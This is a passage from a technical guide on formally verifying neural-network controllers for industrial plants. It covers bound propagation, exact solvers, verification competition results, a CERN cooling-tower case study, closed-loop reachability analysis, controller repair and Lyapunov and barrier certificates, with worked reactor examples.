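The slope $\alpha$ can be any number from 0 to 1. In the example, the upper lines are $(e+1)/2$ for the first unit and $(1-e)/2$ for the second. When the method adds them, $e$ cancels and leaves exactly 1.

Straight lines are not always enough either. Consider

$$u = \text{ReLU}(e) - 2\,\text{ReLU}(e - 0.5)$$

whose output rises to 0.5 at $e = 0.5$ and falls back to 0 at $e = 1$. Let the limit be 0.6. Intervals give an upper bound of 1. The linear method uses the upper line for the first unit and the lower line for the second, because the second has a negative weight:

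$$u \;\le\; \frac{e+1}{2} - 2\alpha\,(e - 0.5)$$

The best slope, $\alpha = 0.25$, gives a bound of 0.75, which is still above the limit. In a deep network, these gaps can build up from layer to layer.

Both methods are sound, because the true output always lies within the computed bounds, but incomplete, because a check can fail when the bounds are too wide even if the network satisfies the property.

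### Exact encodings and branch and bound

An exact method has to account for every unit being either on or off. Mixed-integer programming does this by giving each undecided unit a switch $d$ that must be 0 or 1. With input $z$ between $l$ and $h$, the output $y$ must satisfy

$$y \ge 0, \qquad y \ge z, \qquad y \le h\,d, \qquad y \le z - l\,(1-d)$$

Setting $d = 1$ forces $y = z$, and setting $d = 0$ forces $y = 0$. An optimisation program then finds the largest $u$ that satisfies all the constraints, which is 0.5 in the last example. If $d$ could take fractional values, the constraints would give the same straight upper line as the linear method, so all the gain in accuracy comes from the switches. The switches also account for most of the computing time, so Zangooei and colleagues first run bound propagation to find units that are always on or always off and need no switch.

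A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver treats the same problem as a logical formula. The formula describes the network, with each unit either on or off, and adds the opposite of the requirement, here $u > 0.6$. The solver then looks for values that satisfy the whole formula. With both units off, $u$ is 0. With only the first on, $u = e$, which is at most 0.5 because the second unit turns on beyond that. With both on, $u = 1 - e$, again at most 0.5. The second unit can't be on without the first. No case exceeds 0.6, so the solver returns "unsatisfiable", meaning the requirement holds. If an input violated the requirement, the solver would return "satisfiable" along with such an input.

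With 128 undecided units, listing cases this way would be hopeless. Branch and bound reduces the work by combining fast bounds with splitting:

1. Compute a bound for the whole input range. If it satisfies the requirement, stop.
2. Search for an input that violates the requirement. If one turns up, stop.
3. Otherwise split the problem in two, either by halving an input's range or by fixing one unit as on or off.
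4. Bound each part, discard the parts that satisfy the requirement, and split the others again.

In the last example, one split on the first unit is enough. When that unit is off, the second is off too and $u$ is 0. When it is on, the bound becomes $e - 2\alpha(e - 0.5)$, which equals 0.5 for $\alpha = 0.5$. Two bounds replace the list of cases, and the reduction can be far greater for a large network.

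Once every unit in a part is fixed, the network is linear there and a linear program gives an exact answer. The method therefore always gives an answer, given enough time. Halving input ranges works best with few inputs. Halving each of Tennessee Eastman's 41 measurements once produces about two trillion parts.

The search in step 2 takes much less computation than a proof, and Fink and colleagues rate it as the approach that scales best to large networks. It usually follows the gradient of the network's output towards a violation. It can show that a network violates a requirement, but it cannot prove that the network meets one.

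### What happens with trained DRL policies

Zangooei and colleagues tested these methods on DRL policies that control video streaming, radio resources and data traffic. The policies have about as many inputs as a small process controller. Each query had a 600-second limit, and the researchers recorded queries that reached it as unknown.

The video policy has 25 inputs and chooses one of six picture qualities. One requirement was that a faster connection must not lead to a much lower quality. The researchers trained two networks, one with about 103,000 parameters and one with about 27,000, and both earned nearly the same reward. Verification left about 45% fewer queries unanswered for the smaller network, so an engineer who expects to verify a controller has good reason to try a smaller network before training a large one. Most queries were answered when each input covered 60% to 80% of its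 operating range, but many more went unanswered at 100%.

Different methods also solved different queries. For about 60% of the resolved queries on the larger video network, only one of the two tools finished in time. On the smallest radio policies, with two layers of 32 units, mixed-integer programming solved every query.

Some of the violations were severe. One radio policy chose 3 of 30 resource units for a lightly loaded network, then 29 after its inputs changed by at most 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a process plant, a comparable defect would let measurement noise swing a valve from nearly closed to nearly open.

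Training longer did not reliably remove such defects, and some requirements that held at one stage of training failed at a later one. Zangooei and colleagues also note that a network with a constant output can pass both robustness and monotonicity checks. These checks are therefore useful only for a controller that already performs well.

### How good the tools are

Since 2020, the annual competition VNN-COMP has compared verification tools on the same networks and on hardware of equal cost. Eleven teams entered 13 tools in 2026 (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The 2025 ranking contained seven tools (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

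α,β-CROWN won both times. A team led from the University of Illinois developed the tool, which combines linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors. The α refers to the adjustable slopes in the linear bounds. In 2026 α,β-CROWN scored 2,344 of a possible 2,400 points in the main track and solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems, or 94%. Vibecheck came second with 2,279 points, followed by PyRAT with 1,814 and NeuralSAT with 1,726. Vibecheck, which researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, received no penalties for wrong answers in the main track.

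The competition covers mostly image recognition, but several benchmarks involve control. The table shows how many problems four of the tools solved:

| Benchmark | Problems | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | PyRAT | NNV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 186 | 186 | 186 | 186 | 177 |
| Aircraft taxiing | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Safety certificates for control systems | 12 | 12 | 12 | 11 | 5 |
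| Adaptive cruise control | 50 | 50 | 49 | 49 | 19 |

The collision avoidance networks have five inputs and 300 units each. When researchers first checked them, a single property took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. Three tools now solve every property within the 116-second limit. The safety certificates are networks meant to show that a controller keeps its system within limits, and a tool has to check them over the entire state space, which has two to six variables in these control tasks. Another benchmark tests stability conditions for a drone controller, and only the top two tools proved any of them.

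These results are encouraging for a process controller with a handful of inputs, but less so for one with 41 measurements. The competition's image networks have thousands of inputs, but a typical problem lets each pixel change only slightly, while a controller's requirement usually has to hold over a wide operating range. None of the 30 benchmarks comes from a chemical plant.

### Wrong proofs and rounding errors

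The scoring leaves some doubt about the proofs, because for most problems nobody knows the right answer in advance. A tool that reports a violation has to supply the input that causes it, which the organisers check. Tools supply nothing comparable for a proof, so a reported proof counts as correct unless another tool finds a valid counterexample.

One entrant in the competition, SobolBox, samples the network's outputs and reports success when the sampled range satisfies the requirement. Its developer describes those answers as unsound, yet SobolBox received full marks on the taxiing benchmark, including credit for 59 proofs. On vision transformers, a more complicated kind of image network, the tenth-placed tool, ACT, reported 200 proofs out of 200, while the overall winner reported 123. The benchmark's designers had removed most problems with known counterexamples, and they warn that it may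 not expose unsound tools. ACT's proofs could all be valid, but the competition could not have shown it if some were not.

Another benchmark contains counterexamples designed to be hard for standard search methods to find. α,β-CROWN found 45 counterexamples across its 60 problems, while SuperSimple, which uses an ordinary gradient search, found none.

Even a correct algorithm has to deal with rounding. Most verification methods assume exact real arithmetic, but computers store a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. Suppose the limit on $u$ is 1.5, and the network outputs 1.50003 on one machine and 1.49998 on another for the same input. The input is then a counterexample only on the first machine.

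Earlier competitions accepted violations within a small tolerance, which could make two contradictory answers both count as correct. In 2026 the organisers required the input to meet the specification exactly and ran the network in one fixed software environment. If the output violated the requirement exactly, the counterexample was valid. If the output violated the requirement only when a tolerance of 0.0001 was allowed, the tool still received full points, but the result could not be used against a tool that had reported a proof.

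The conflict persists in the cruise control results. α,β-CROWN solved all 50 problems, with 34 proofs and 16 counterexamples, while Vibecheck and PyRAT each received credit for 17 counterexamples. At least one problem must therefore have earned points for both a proof and a counterexample. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that no tolerance rule can settle such borderline cases independently of the software that runs the network.

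The results need to hold for the software running in the plant's controller, so an engineer can rerun each counterexample there and prove a slightly stricter limit, such as 1.49 instead of 1.5, to leave room for rounding. Independent checking of the proofs would also help. In the longer term, the organisers want to require tools to produce proofs that another program can verify.

### The cooling towers at CERN

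In *Verification of neural networks meets PLC code*, Lopez-Miguel, Fernández Adiego and colleagues (2023) checked a network for the cooling towers of CERN's Large Hadron Collider. The network is meant to run on a programmable logic controller (PLC), a type of rugged computer that controls much industrial equipment. It imitates an MPC controller that needed too much memory and computing time for a PLC. It was not trained by reinforcement learning, but static verification works the same way however a network was trained.

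The network receives three temperatures and has four hidden layers of eight units. It chooses between running the fan (ventilation), letting the water cool in a natural draught (showering) and bypassing the tower, and it also sets the fan speed. The researchers checked six kinds of property:

- Each of the three modes is reachable from some input.
- Each of four ranges of fan speed is reachable.
- In ventilation mode, the fan runs at 60% to 100% of full speed.
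- Rising temperatures do not switch the tower out of ventilation mode.
- No calculation overflows when the network computes its mode scores.
- Small changes in the inputs do not change the mode.

They used three tools: PLCverif, CERN's own program, which checks the PLC code directly; Z3, a general SMT solver; and nnenum, a specialised network verifier. The only property without a counterexample was the absence of overflow. For the two reachability properties, a counterexample is a good result because it is an input that produces the desired mode or speed. For the sixth property, a counterexample marks a border between two modes, which any controller that switches modes must have.

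The fan speed result was a real defect. The network could select ventilation and set a fan speed outside the permitted range. The same violation appeared when the researchers entered the three temperatures into a simulator of the PLC.

nnenum was faster than PLCverif but covered less. It needed less than a second per property, but the researchers had to translate the network by hand, leave out its final layer and split it in two. PLCverif could express all six properties and checked the code that would run on the controller, but it took 2,469 seconds to check the fan speed limit alone. Trying every input was faster than both PLCverif and Z3 on most properties. With temperatures in steps of 0.1 °C, there were only 273,921 input combinations, and testing all of them for all properties took 288 seconds. One more input with 100 possible values would raise that time to eight hours.

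The study also shows that a requirement can change when it is written as a formula. As described in words, the fourth property covers any rise in temperature from any state in ventilation mode, but the published formula requires ventilation only when the three temperatures exceed 23.6, 23.0 and 14.1 °C. The published formula for the fan speed limit lacks the "NOT" that begins the other five, and read literally it would fail at normal speeds. The simulator run is therefore better evidence of the defect than the tool's result. An engineer who reviews a proof should read the formula itself and try it on a few inputs with known answers.

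Lopez-Miguel and colleagues describe the network as a preliminary version and leave properties of the closed loop to future work. CERN's *BE ICS activities* notes that the network had not yet been deployed.

### Good actions in an unstable loop

A static proof can be correct and complete even if the controller does not stabilize the plant. Suppose training produced a network that computes $u = -0.1x$ for the example reactor. For $x$ between −2 and 2, its action stays within the cooling limits. It cools whenever the reactor is too hot, cools more as the temperature rises, and changes its output by only 0.001 when its input changes by 0.01. It therefore passes checks of range, direction, monotonicity and robustness. But the closed loop is $x_{\text{next}} = 1.1x$, so a deviation of 1 exceeds the limit of 2 after eight steps.

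This network would have failed the earlier requirement of at least half of full cooling between 1 and 4. But finding a static requirement strong enough to guarantee stability takes knowledge of the plant. For a rule $u = -kx$ without cooling limits, the reactor is stable only if $k$ is between 0.2 and 2.2, limits that follow from the heating factor of 1.2. With three steps of dead time, even $k = 0.5$ is unstable. A static check of the network gives the same result with or without the dead time because it doesn't include the plant.

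If a model is available, an engineer can sometimes put it into the static check by adding the plant equation to the network as one more layer. The combined network takes the current deviation and outputs the next one. For the reactor, the property to prove is

$$-2 \le x \le 2 \;\Rightarrow\; -2 \le 1.2x + \pi(x) \le 2$$

Any network that satisfies this property makes the range from −2 to 2 invariant. The rule $u = -0.5x$ satisfies the property, but interval bounds treat the heating and the cooling as independent and give 3.4, which is too loose to prove it. Linear bounds keep the dependence between the two and give 1.4, which proves the property. The safety certificates in VNN-COMP combine controller and plant in a similar way.

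This shortcut needs an invariant set, and the permitted range often isn't one. A controller may let the temperature leave that range from some starting states and still be safe from the states where the plant actually starts. To show that it is safe from those states, the engineer has to follow the possible states through many steps, and the overestimate from each step carries into the next.

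## Bounding every trajectory of the closed loop over a finite time

Reachability analysis starts with a set that contains every possible initial state of the plant. It then computes a set that contains every state the plant could occupy one control step later, another for two steps later, and so on. If none of these sets overlaps the unsafe states, no trajectory becomes unsafe during the time they cover. The method needs the network's weights and a plant model whose equations the analysis tool can handle.

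### One step, repeated

A basic reachability tool repeats three operations:

1. Bound the actions that the network can choose for states in the current set, for instance with linear bound propagation.
2. Apply the plant model to those states and actions, with every disturbance the engineer allows, and enclose the results in a set with a simple shape, such as a box.
3. If the new set overlaps the unsafe states, stop and report "unknown". Otherwise, go back to the first operation with the new set.

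Under $u = -0.5x$, the example reactor follows $x_{\text{next}} = 0.7x$. If the starting deviation is anywhere between 1 and 2, the exact set of possible deviations is [0.7, 1.4] after one step and [0.49, 0.98] after two, both well below the limit of 2. Model errors can be included as a disturbance $w$. If a $w$ between −0.1 and 0.1 covers all of the model's error in one step, the two sets widen to [0.6, 1.5] and [0.32, 1.15].

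Tools usually can't compute the exact sets for a nonlinear plant, so they compute larger sets that contain them. *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) explains why this is safe. If the current set contains every state the plant can be in, the next set does too, because adding states to a set can only add successors.

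A real plant's state also keeps changing between control actions. Alhazmi's control actions are 36 seconds apart, and in that time a pressure could exceed its limit and fall back. Tools for continuous plants therefore enclose the states between steps as well. Xie and Alanwar certify only a discrete-time model, but they list the extra bounds a continuous plant would need.

### When a finite calculation covers all time

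A calculation over 100 steps normally proves safety for 100 steps. That may be enough for a batch with a fixed end, but not for a column that runs for months. The guarantee has no time limit if the newest set lies inside the one before it. The tool has already shown that every state in the previous set leads to a state in the newest set, so the same is true of every state in the newest set. The newest set is therefore invariant, and the loop stays in it as long as the model and its disturbance bounds hold.

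Whether this happens can depend on the starting set. If the engineer starts from [1, 2], even the exact sets for the reactor never pass the test. The next set is [0.7, 1.4], which is not inside [1, 2], and later sets keep moving towards zero. If the engineer starts from the larger set [0, 2], the next set is [0, 1.4], which passes immediately.

A tool can also work backwards from the unsafe states to find which states could lead to them. On the reactor, a deviation above 2 can only follow a deviation above 2.5 one step earlier, which is already over the limit. The same holds on the cold side, so a single backward step proves that the reactor never leaves the permitted range if it starts inside it. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) combines forward and backward analysis. Researchers have studied the backward direction far less,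 partly because it is hard to compute which inputs of a network lead to a given set of outputs.

### How a safe loop fails the check

Suppose a tool bounds the heating term $1.2x$ and the cooling $u$ separately and then adds the two intervals. For the reactor starting between 1 and 2, the first step gives

$$1.2x \in [1.2,\;2.4], \quad u \in [-1,\;-0.5] \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; x_{\text{next}} \in [0.2,\;1.9]$$

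and the second gives

$$1.2x \in [0.24,\;2.28], \quad u \in [-0.95,\;-0.1] \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; x_{\text{next}} \in [-0.71,\;2.18]$$

The second set crosses the limit of 2, so the tool reports "unknown", although the true deviation is below 1 by then. The first step's upper bound of 1.9 combines the hottest state with the weakest cooling, but the network applies the weakest cooling only at the coolest state. At each step, the true set shrinks to 0.7 times its width, while the computed set grows to 1.7 times its width because the cooling widens it instead of narrowing it.

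Boxes cause a second kind of growth, the wrapping effect, which occurs even without a network. For example, suppose the state of a plant with two state variables rotates by 45 degrees around the operating point at each step. A square set of states keeps its size as it rotates, but an upright box around the rotated square is 1.41 times as wide. If the tool draws a new box at every step, the box after ten steps is 32 times as wide as the true square. Early closed-loop tools handled the network and the plant separately and passed only sets between them. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) attributes their rapidly compounding errors to the wrapping effect.

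### Keeping the sets small

One remedy is to keep track of where each quantity came from. The starting set can be written as $x = 1.5 + 0.5a$, where the symbol $a$ stands for an unknown number between −1 and 1. The heating and the cooling then share this symbol:

$$1.2x + u = (1.8 + 0.6a) + (-0.75 - 0.25a) = 1.05 + 0.35a$$

This gives exactly [0.7, 1.4], and the next step gives exactly [0.49, 0.98]. A set described by several such symbols is a zonotope. A polynomial zonotope also allows powers and products of the symbols, which helps with nonlinear plants.

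A Taylor model, the most common choice for nonlinear plants, is a polynomial plus an interval that bounds everything the polynomial leaves out, as Shen and Chou (2026) define it in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics and Controllers*. Take the reactor with the extra reaction heat, $x_{\text{next}} = 0.7x + 0.1x^3$, and a start between 0 and 1, so that $x = 0.5 + 0.5a$. If the tool keeps the constant and linear terms and bounds the rest, it gets

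$$x_{\text{next}} \in 0.3625 + 0.3875a + [0,\;0.05]$$

or [−0.025, 0.8] in total. The true set is [0, 0.8], so the loss in this step is small.

Each further step enlarges the error interval. Once that interval is large, the method behaves like plain interval arithmetic and errors build up fast, according to *Verification of Autonomous Systems with Optimal Controllers* (2026). The usual remedy, shrink wrapping, replaces the set with a slightly larger one whose error interval is small again.

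Taylor models also work badly on wide sets, because a Taylor polynomial is most accurate near one point. For some functions, such as a sharp but smooth switch between two controller modes, raising the polynomial's degree increases the error once the set exceeds a certain width. Xie and Alanwar instead fit Chebyshev polynomials to the whole set. On a standard difficult function, $1/(1+25x^2)$ between −1 and 1, their degree-10 Taylor enclosure was about 30 million times as wide as the true range, while the Chebyshev enclosure of the same degree was 1.3 times as wide as the true range. If the plant's equations are polynomials, the two methods give identical results.

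Splitting the starting set can be combined with any of these methods. With plain intervals, splitting [1, 2] in half makes it possible to prove that the reactor is safe for three steps instead of one. Proving safety for ten steps takes 52 pieces. Splitting the range of each of four state variables into 52 pieces would produce 7.3 million boxes, so tools improve the sets first and use splitting sparingly.

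### What current tools can prove

The annual ARCH-COMP competition compares reachability tools on closed loops with neural network controllers. In 2026 it compared four tools on 12 benchmarks, according to *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026). CORA uses polynomial zonotopes. JuliaReach combines Taylor models for the plant with zonotopes for the network, and CROWN-Reach combines Taylor models with the linear bounds of α,β-CROWN. The fourth tool, immrax, simulates the lower and upper bounds of the state as one larger system, so a single simulated trajectory encloses all the real ones. The tool builds on *Interval Reachability of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2023).

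The table gives results for seven cases:

| Case | State variables | Control steps | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 50 | Proved, 3 s | Proved, 3 s | Proved, 0.5 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | Proved, 33 s | Proved, 3,466 s | Unknown |
| Airplane | 12 | 20 | Violation, 7 s | Violation, 6 s | Violation, 2 s |
| Robot navigation, ordinary training | 4 | 30 | Proved, 412 s | Proved, 135 s | Not proved |
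| Robot navigation, training on sets | 4 | 30 | Proved, 2 s | Proved, 22 s | Proved, 8 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | Unknown | No result | Unknown |
| Pole balancing on a cart | 4 | About 500 | Proved for a smaller start set | Unknown | No result |

The 12 benchmarks are vehicles, aircraft, spacecraft, pendulums and similar mechanical systems, not process plants. They have at most 12 state variables and time spans of 0.4 to 40 seconds, and their networks have no more than a thousand neurons. Tennessee Eastman is much larger, with 50 state variables. A single reactor with one temperature and a few concentrations is no larger than the solved benchmarks, so a proof for its controller is a realistic goal if the engineer has the equations, though any dead time would add variables.

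The difficulty depends on more than the number of state variables. CORA verified the 12-variable quadrotor in half a minute, but no tool has solved the four-variable docking task, in which a spacecraft must obey a speed limit that falls as it approaches its target. Simulated runs look stable, but the set of states CORA computes grows rapidly, which Sasaki and colleagues attribute to the nonlinear speed limit. The task also leaves little room for overestimates, since the fastest permitted starting speed is 0.396 metres per second and the limit at the nearest starting point is 0.403. On the cart, the controller acts so often that errors have many more steps in which to build up.

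The size of the starting set matters as much as whether the proof succeeded. CORA's result for the cart covers 40% of the original range in each of four variables, which is less than 3% of the original set by volume. JuliaReach can prove the quadrotor safe from a set covering 1% of the original range in each of six variables, or a trillionth of the original volume. An engineer reviewing such a proof should check that the set includes the states in which operators will switch the controller on.

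The result can also depend on how the model connects the network to the plant. Three tools model each action as fixed until the next control step, as it would be on a plant, while immrax models the action as updating continuously. On the single pendulum, the three tools proved the requirement and immrax found a violation. For another benchmark, the control of a rigid body's orientation, the competition report's table lists a violation for immrax, but its text describes a proof.

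The list of solved and unsolved cases barely changed between 2025 and 2026, although JuliaReach became much faster on several of them. The training method made a larger difference. The two navigation networks have the same architecture, but CORA verified the one trained on whole sets of states about 180 times as fast as the one trained on single points.

### Finding out why a proof failed

After an "unknown" result, the first step is to check whether the loop is really unsafe. CORA's developers simulate random runs before they attempt a proof. If a run violates the requirement, they recompute that trajectory with guaranteed bounds, because ordinary simulation has rounding and integration errors. If no run violates it, smaller sets or more splitting may still produce a proof.

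Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers*, tried three reachability methods on a simplified spacecraft docking task, and all three failed. Working forwards, they could not find a sequence of sets that ended inside the docking region. Working backwards, they could not compute large enough sets of earlier states. In the third method, they divided the states into cells and drew an arrow from one cell to another if any state in the first could reach the second. They needed a graph without cycles to show that the spacecraft always arrives, but they kept finding cycles, even with finer cells. Such a cycle may not match any real trajectory, because the arrow leaving a cell can start from a different state than the one the previous arrow reached.

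### Repairing the controller

If the violation is real, or the engineer can't rule it out, the remaining option is to change the controller. Blocking the last action before the violation may be too late. If the example reactor had a limit of 6 instead of 2, a deviation of 5.5 would be permitted, but even with full cooling it would rise to 5.6, 5.72, 5.86 and then 6.04. The controller would have to act before the deviation passed 5. Kresse and colleagues use the term "losing set" for the states from which no available action can prevent a later violation.

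Their repair method, ReachECO, searches for the last step at which another action would have helped:

1. It computes reachable sets forwards until one of them could enter the unsafe states or the known part of the losing set.
2. For the states that cause the problem, it looks for a different action that is safe for one step.
3. If there is none, it moves back one step and looks for actions that keep the plant safe for two steps, then moves back again if necessary.
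4. It combines the required changes, keeps the new controller close to the old one, and repeats the forward calculation from the earliest step that the changes affect.

ReachECO works on controllers that divide the state space into many small boxes and use one fixed action in each. Kresse and colleagues use networks of small lookup tables, which standard gradient methods can train. Because the action is constant within a box, the tool can use its exact value instead of bounding the network's output. A repair adds a small circuit that detects the affected boxes and corrects the action there, leaving the controller's output unchanged everywhere else.

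Kresse and colleagues tested ReachECO on three vehicle tasks. In the first, a car must not hit the car in front. All five trained controllers needed repair, and ReachECO made them safe for unlimited time from about 96% of the states in which a collision was still avoidable. Their average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861. When they supplied the losing set in advance, repair and verification took about 2 seconds and altered 8% of the policy. Retraining the same controllers on the failures that a verifier found also led to a proof, but took 25 seconds and altered 97% of the policy.

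On the docking task, ReachECO certified three controllers for a larger starting region than the competition uses and for the whole run to docking, which takes more than 850 steps. These were new lookup-table controllers, so the competition's own network remains unverified. One needed no repair. Another broke the speed limit in 24% of simulated runs before ReachECO repaired it by changing 3,309 boxes, less than 0.001% of the total.

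The third task was to steer a car around two obstacles. The original controller had no failures in 1,000 simulated runs, yet its reachable set touched an obstacle at the third step. ReachECO changed 39 boxes in 42 seconds, and the new controller passed. Simulated runs rarely visited some of those boxes. The result does not show whether the repair removed a rare collision that the simulations missed or one that existed only in the overestimated sets.

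Kresse and colleagues prove that ReachECO always finishes and that any controller it certifies is safe in the model for the stated time. They also prove that it finds a repair whenever one exists among the actions it searches, provided the overestimated sets are tight enough to confirm that repair and the step that combines the changes does not run out of time. These proofs do not cover errors in the plant model beyond those the engineer has included, and they do not show that the plant settles at its setpoint. The three tasks have at most four state variables, and the researchers wrote the bounds on the plant's motion separately for each task. They name larger systems as the most important open problem.

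### Training with the verifier in the loop

An older approach uses reachable sets during training to make the finished controller easier to verify. Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, add a penalty to the training objective whenever the computed reachable set overlaps the unsafe states. They start with a short time span and lengthen it in stages, repeatedly returning to starting states that failed or nearly failed earlier. If safety is still unproven for some starting states, they train additional controllers for those states, and the system chooses a controller based on its starting state.

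On a lane-following task, the controller was verified safe for 80 steps from every starting state, while none of the comparison methods got beyond 8. On three tasks with a vehicle or a drone among obstacles, safety was verified for 50 steps, compared with at most 14 for the other methods. The verified controller earned less reward than the best alternative on lane following (214 compared with 383), but it earned the highest reward of any method on the vehicle task.

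Unlike ReachECO, this approach works with ordinary neural networks. However, each round of retraining can change the controller's behaviour everywhere, and the process may never produce a proof. The guarantee is also limited in time. At 36 seconds per control step, 80 steps would cover 48 minutes, which might suit a short batch but not continuous operation.

Wu and colleagues also assume that the plant model is itself a ReLU network, known exactly and free of disturbances. This may suit an engineer who has plant records but no equations, since such a network can be trained on the records. The proof then applies only to the learned model. To extend it to the plant, the engineer has to add a bound on the model's one-step error to the reachable set at every step, which makes the sets larger and the proof harder to obtain.

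## Proving stability with Lyapunov and barrier functions

Reachability analysis follows the control loop step by step, so its errors grow and its guarantee usually covers only a fixed time. Lyapunov and barrier functions avoid both problems. The engineer finds a function of the state, proves that every step changes its value in the right direction, and obtains a guarantee with no time limit. The hard parts are finding the function and checking the one-step condition at every state of a region.

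### The conditions for a discrete-time loop

Let $F(x)$ be the closed loop's next state from state $x$. As before, a Lyapunov function $V$ is zero at the operating point, and everywhere else it is positive and satisfies $V(F(x)) < V(x)$. Tools usually check these conditions only on a limited region $D$ around the operating point.

These conditions prove asymptotic stability, but they do not show that every state in $D$ returns to the equilibrium. Suppose $D$ is the square from −1 to 1 in two variables and $V = x^2 + 4y^2$. The state could jump from $(0, 0.9)$, where $V$ is 3.24, to $(1.5, 0)$, where $V$ is 2.25. $V$ has fallen as required, but the state is now outside $D$, where the conditions have not been checked. The engineer therefore looks for a level $c$ such that all states with $V \le c$ lie inside $D$. A state that starts in this sublevel set cannot leave it, because $V$ would have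 to rise. Here the largest such level is 1, which gives an ellipse covering 39% of the square.

If $V$ is a neural network, it can also take low values far outside the region where it was trained. Serry and colleagues therefore use the tool to prove separately that the next state stays in the region.

A barrier function $B$ has to satisfy different conditions:

- $B(x) \ge 0$ at every possible starting state.
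- $B(x) < 0$ at every unsafe state.
- If $B(x) \ge 0$, then $B(F(x)) \ge 0$.

The loop starts where $B \ge 0$ and each step keeps it there, so it never reaches an unsafe state. In continuous time, checking the boundary, where $B = 0$, can be enough because a continuous trajectory has to cross it to become unsafe. *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) works through such an example. A discrete-time loop can jump over the boundary, so the engineer has to check the whole region where $B \ge 0$.

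A barrier function proves safety but not convergence. For example, $B = 4 - x^2$ is a valid barrier function for the limit of 2 under the weak rule $u = -0.2x$, even though the example reactor never leaves its starting state. A Lyapunov function proves both properties if one of its sublevel sets contains all the starting states and no unsafe ones.

### The certified regions of the example reactor

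Under the rule $u = -0.5x$, clipped to $[-1, 1]$, $V = x^2$ certifies every start with $|x| < 5$, as proved earlier. No other function could certify a larger region, because the reactor stays at 5 if it starts there and moves further away from any higher start. From 6, for example, it goes to 6.2, 6.44 and 6.73.

Now add a disturbance $w$ of up to 0.2 in either direction. $V$ has to fall for every permitted value of $w$, so the worst case counts:

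- Above 2, where the plant gets full cooling, the next deviation can be as large as $1.2x - 1 + 0.2 = 1.2x - 0.8$. This exceeds $x$ once $x$ is above 4.
- Below 2, it can be as large as $0.7x + 0.2$. This is smaller than $x$ only if $x$ is above about 0.67.

The range from −4 to 4 is therefore invariant, and a deviation that starts strictly inside it shrinks towards 0.67 or less. It need not shrink further, because a constant disturbance of 0.2 holds the reactor at 0.67. Control engineers call this result ultimate boundedness. Whether it is good enough depends on the process, since a deviation of 0.67 might ruin the product even if it doesn't harm the vessel.

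As the disturbance grows, the certified range shrinks from both ends. When the disturbance reaches 0.6, the two limits meet at a deviation of 2, and $V$ is no longer guaranteed to decrease anywhere.

### Training a candidate and searching for violations

The function $x^2$ works for this reactor but fails on many stable loops. One of them is the same reactor with one step of dead time. Leave out the cooling limits and let $y$ be the cooling move already on its way:

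$$x_{\text{next}} = 1.2x + y, \qquad y_{\text{next}} = -0.5x$$

An engineer could look for a suitable $V$ by hand. For larger loops, a program does it in a cycle:

1. Train a candidate $V$ on a sample of states, with a penalty wherever it violates a condition.
2. Search the whole region for a state that violates a condition.
3. If the search finds one, add it to the sample and train again.
4. If the search proves that there is none, stop.

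Suppose the program starts with $V = x^2 + y^2$. The search finds the state $(1, 0)$, which leads to $(1.2, -0.5)$, so $V$ rises from 1 to 1.69. Training with this state might give $V = x^2 + 1.2xy + y^2$, which falls there from 1 to 0.97. The next search finds $(0, 1)$, which leads to $(1, 0)$ and leaves $V$ at 1. After another round the program might arrive at

$$V = x^2 + 2.4xy + 2y^2$$

Substituting the plant equations shows that this function's value halves at every step from every state, so the search finds no counterexample and the proof is complete.

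The certified region can still be much smaller than the true one. With a safety limit of 2 on the temperature, the largest usable sublevel set is $V \le 1.12$. If no cooling move is under way, this set contains starting deviations up to 1.06, but the reactor stays within the limit from deviations up to 1.67. A different function might certify more of that range, which is one reason to train $V$ as a flexible neural network instead of using a fixed quadratic formula.

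Hu, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*, run this cycle with two small networks, one for $V$ and one for the controller, and train both together. They subtract each network's output at the operating point, so that $V(0) = 0$ holds exactly for any weights. The program first searches for violations with methods that need little computation, such as following the gradient towards states where the penalty is large. It calls dReal, an SMT solver for nonlinear functions, only if these methods find nothing. dReal splits the region into boxes and bounds the conditions on each. If it returns a box that it could not verify, the program samples states around that box and trains on those that actually violate a condition.

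Bechihi and Kapnopoulos (2025), in *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems*, shrink the estimated region of attraction when a check fails, instead of retraining. They divide the region into small cells and check each one with dReal. When a cell fails, they discard it along with every cell where the Lyapunov function $V$ is as high or higher. In their two examples, all the failures were at the edge of the region, so little of it was lost.

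An "unsatisfiable" answer from the solver proves that the condition holds, but "δ-sat" means only that a slightly relaxed version of the question has a solution. Cao and colleagues stress that a δ-sat answer neither confirms nor refutes the original condition. They rechecked 19 certificates that other published methods had accepted under their own rules, and only 11 passed without any relaxation. Of the eight that failed, four got δ-sat answers.

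Training the controller together with $V$ makes a proof easier to find, but the controller is then trained for provable stability rather than to maximise a reward. For an existing DRL controller, the engineer can freeze the policy and train only $V$. If this fails to produce a proof, the loop may be unstable, the network for $V$ may be too small, or the training may have got stuck.

### Why the operating point needs its own proof

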